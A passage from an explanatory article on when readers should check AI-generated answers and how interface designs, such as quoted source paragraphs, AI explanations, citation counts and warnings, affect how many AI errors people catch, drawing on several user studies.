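| Probability that the check reveals it | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of acting on the error | $1 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit of checking | $0.05 | $250 |
| Cost of eight minutes at $20 an hour | $2.67 | $2.67 |

For the lighthouse, opening even one page would cost $0.33, more than six times the expected benefit. For the drug, the check would still be worthwhile if only 1% of answers were wrong and the check caught only a tenth of those errors, because the expected benefit would be $5. With the probabilities in the table, the check breaks even when an error would cost about $53.

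People can therefore click few citations overall and still be careful, provided they check when a mistake would have serious consequences. Many respondents to the Reuters Institute survey said they verify answers about health and politics elsewhere, but the browsing studies don't report separate click rates for such questions.

The reader also has to guess *p* and *d*. Citations may make *p* seem lower than it is, and opening more pages does not always raise *d*. In the Estby example, *d* is zero because none of the eight links leads to the right year. For a drug dose, a pharmacist or an official guideline may be a better check than eight pages that the same system selected.

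### Designs that make checking easier

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce the time per check. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, had 162 people each judge 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

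The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these two numbers also reveal approximately how many errors people caught:

$$\text{share of errors caught}\approx\frac12+\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{acceptance}}{2\times 0.3}$$

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per answer | Accuracy (%) | Acceptance (%) | Errors caught (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
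|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 74 | 9 |
| Three quoted paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 81 | 16 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 40 | 2 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the AI explanations made people miss more than half of the errors. Participants who saw these explanations were as confident in their judgements as the others. Checking against the quoted paragraphs took 28% less time than checking against the full article, and people were no worse at catching errors. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people were less accurate with the paragraphs than with the full article, but the difference was not statistically significant.

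The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, but a claim checker designed to look for errors would probably have done so more often. They also excluded articles for which participants had hardly looked at the material, so their results apply to people who check and do not show whether quotations would lead more people to check.

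Quotations may also be less useful when errors are rare. If only 5 of 100 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in this test, people shown quoted paragraphs would reject 4 of the wrong answers and about 15 of the right ones. They might reject fewer answers if they knew the system was usually right.

Whether to show links alone or add an explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people's error rate with links alone was 8.7 percentage points lower than with links and an explanation when the AI was wrong, but 6.5 points higher when it was right. Adding the explanation therefore improves overall accuracy once the AI is right more than 57% of the time (8.7 / 15.2). Most current systems probably exceed that on ordinary questions, so a company that wants the most correct decisions overall would include explanations, even though people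 would then miss more of the AI's remaining errors.

More citations may encourage people to check. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of participants who saw five citations per answer looked at an address at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. The researchers assigned the number of citations at random, so it probably caused the difference, although participants with five citations were also more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

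Warnings on weak claims would tell people where to look, but the evidence for them is mixed. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier studies highlighted uncertain parts of an answer or added expressions of doubt, and only some versions helped. In their own experiment, visible errors may have worked as warnings. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. One contradictory explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is clearly less than the two thirds the answer claimed. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight contradictions, but did not test this.

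Quoted passages help people check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the source is right. If the Estby system quoted each of the seven pages that give the year as 1978, the reader could confirm in seconds that the sources support that year, even though it is wrong. Showing the harbour authority's year, 1987, beside them would at least reveal that the sources disagree.
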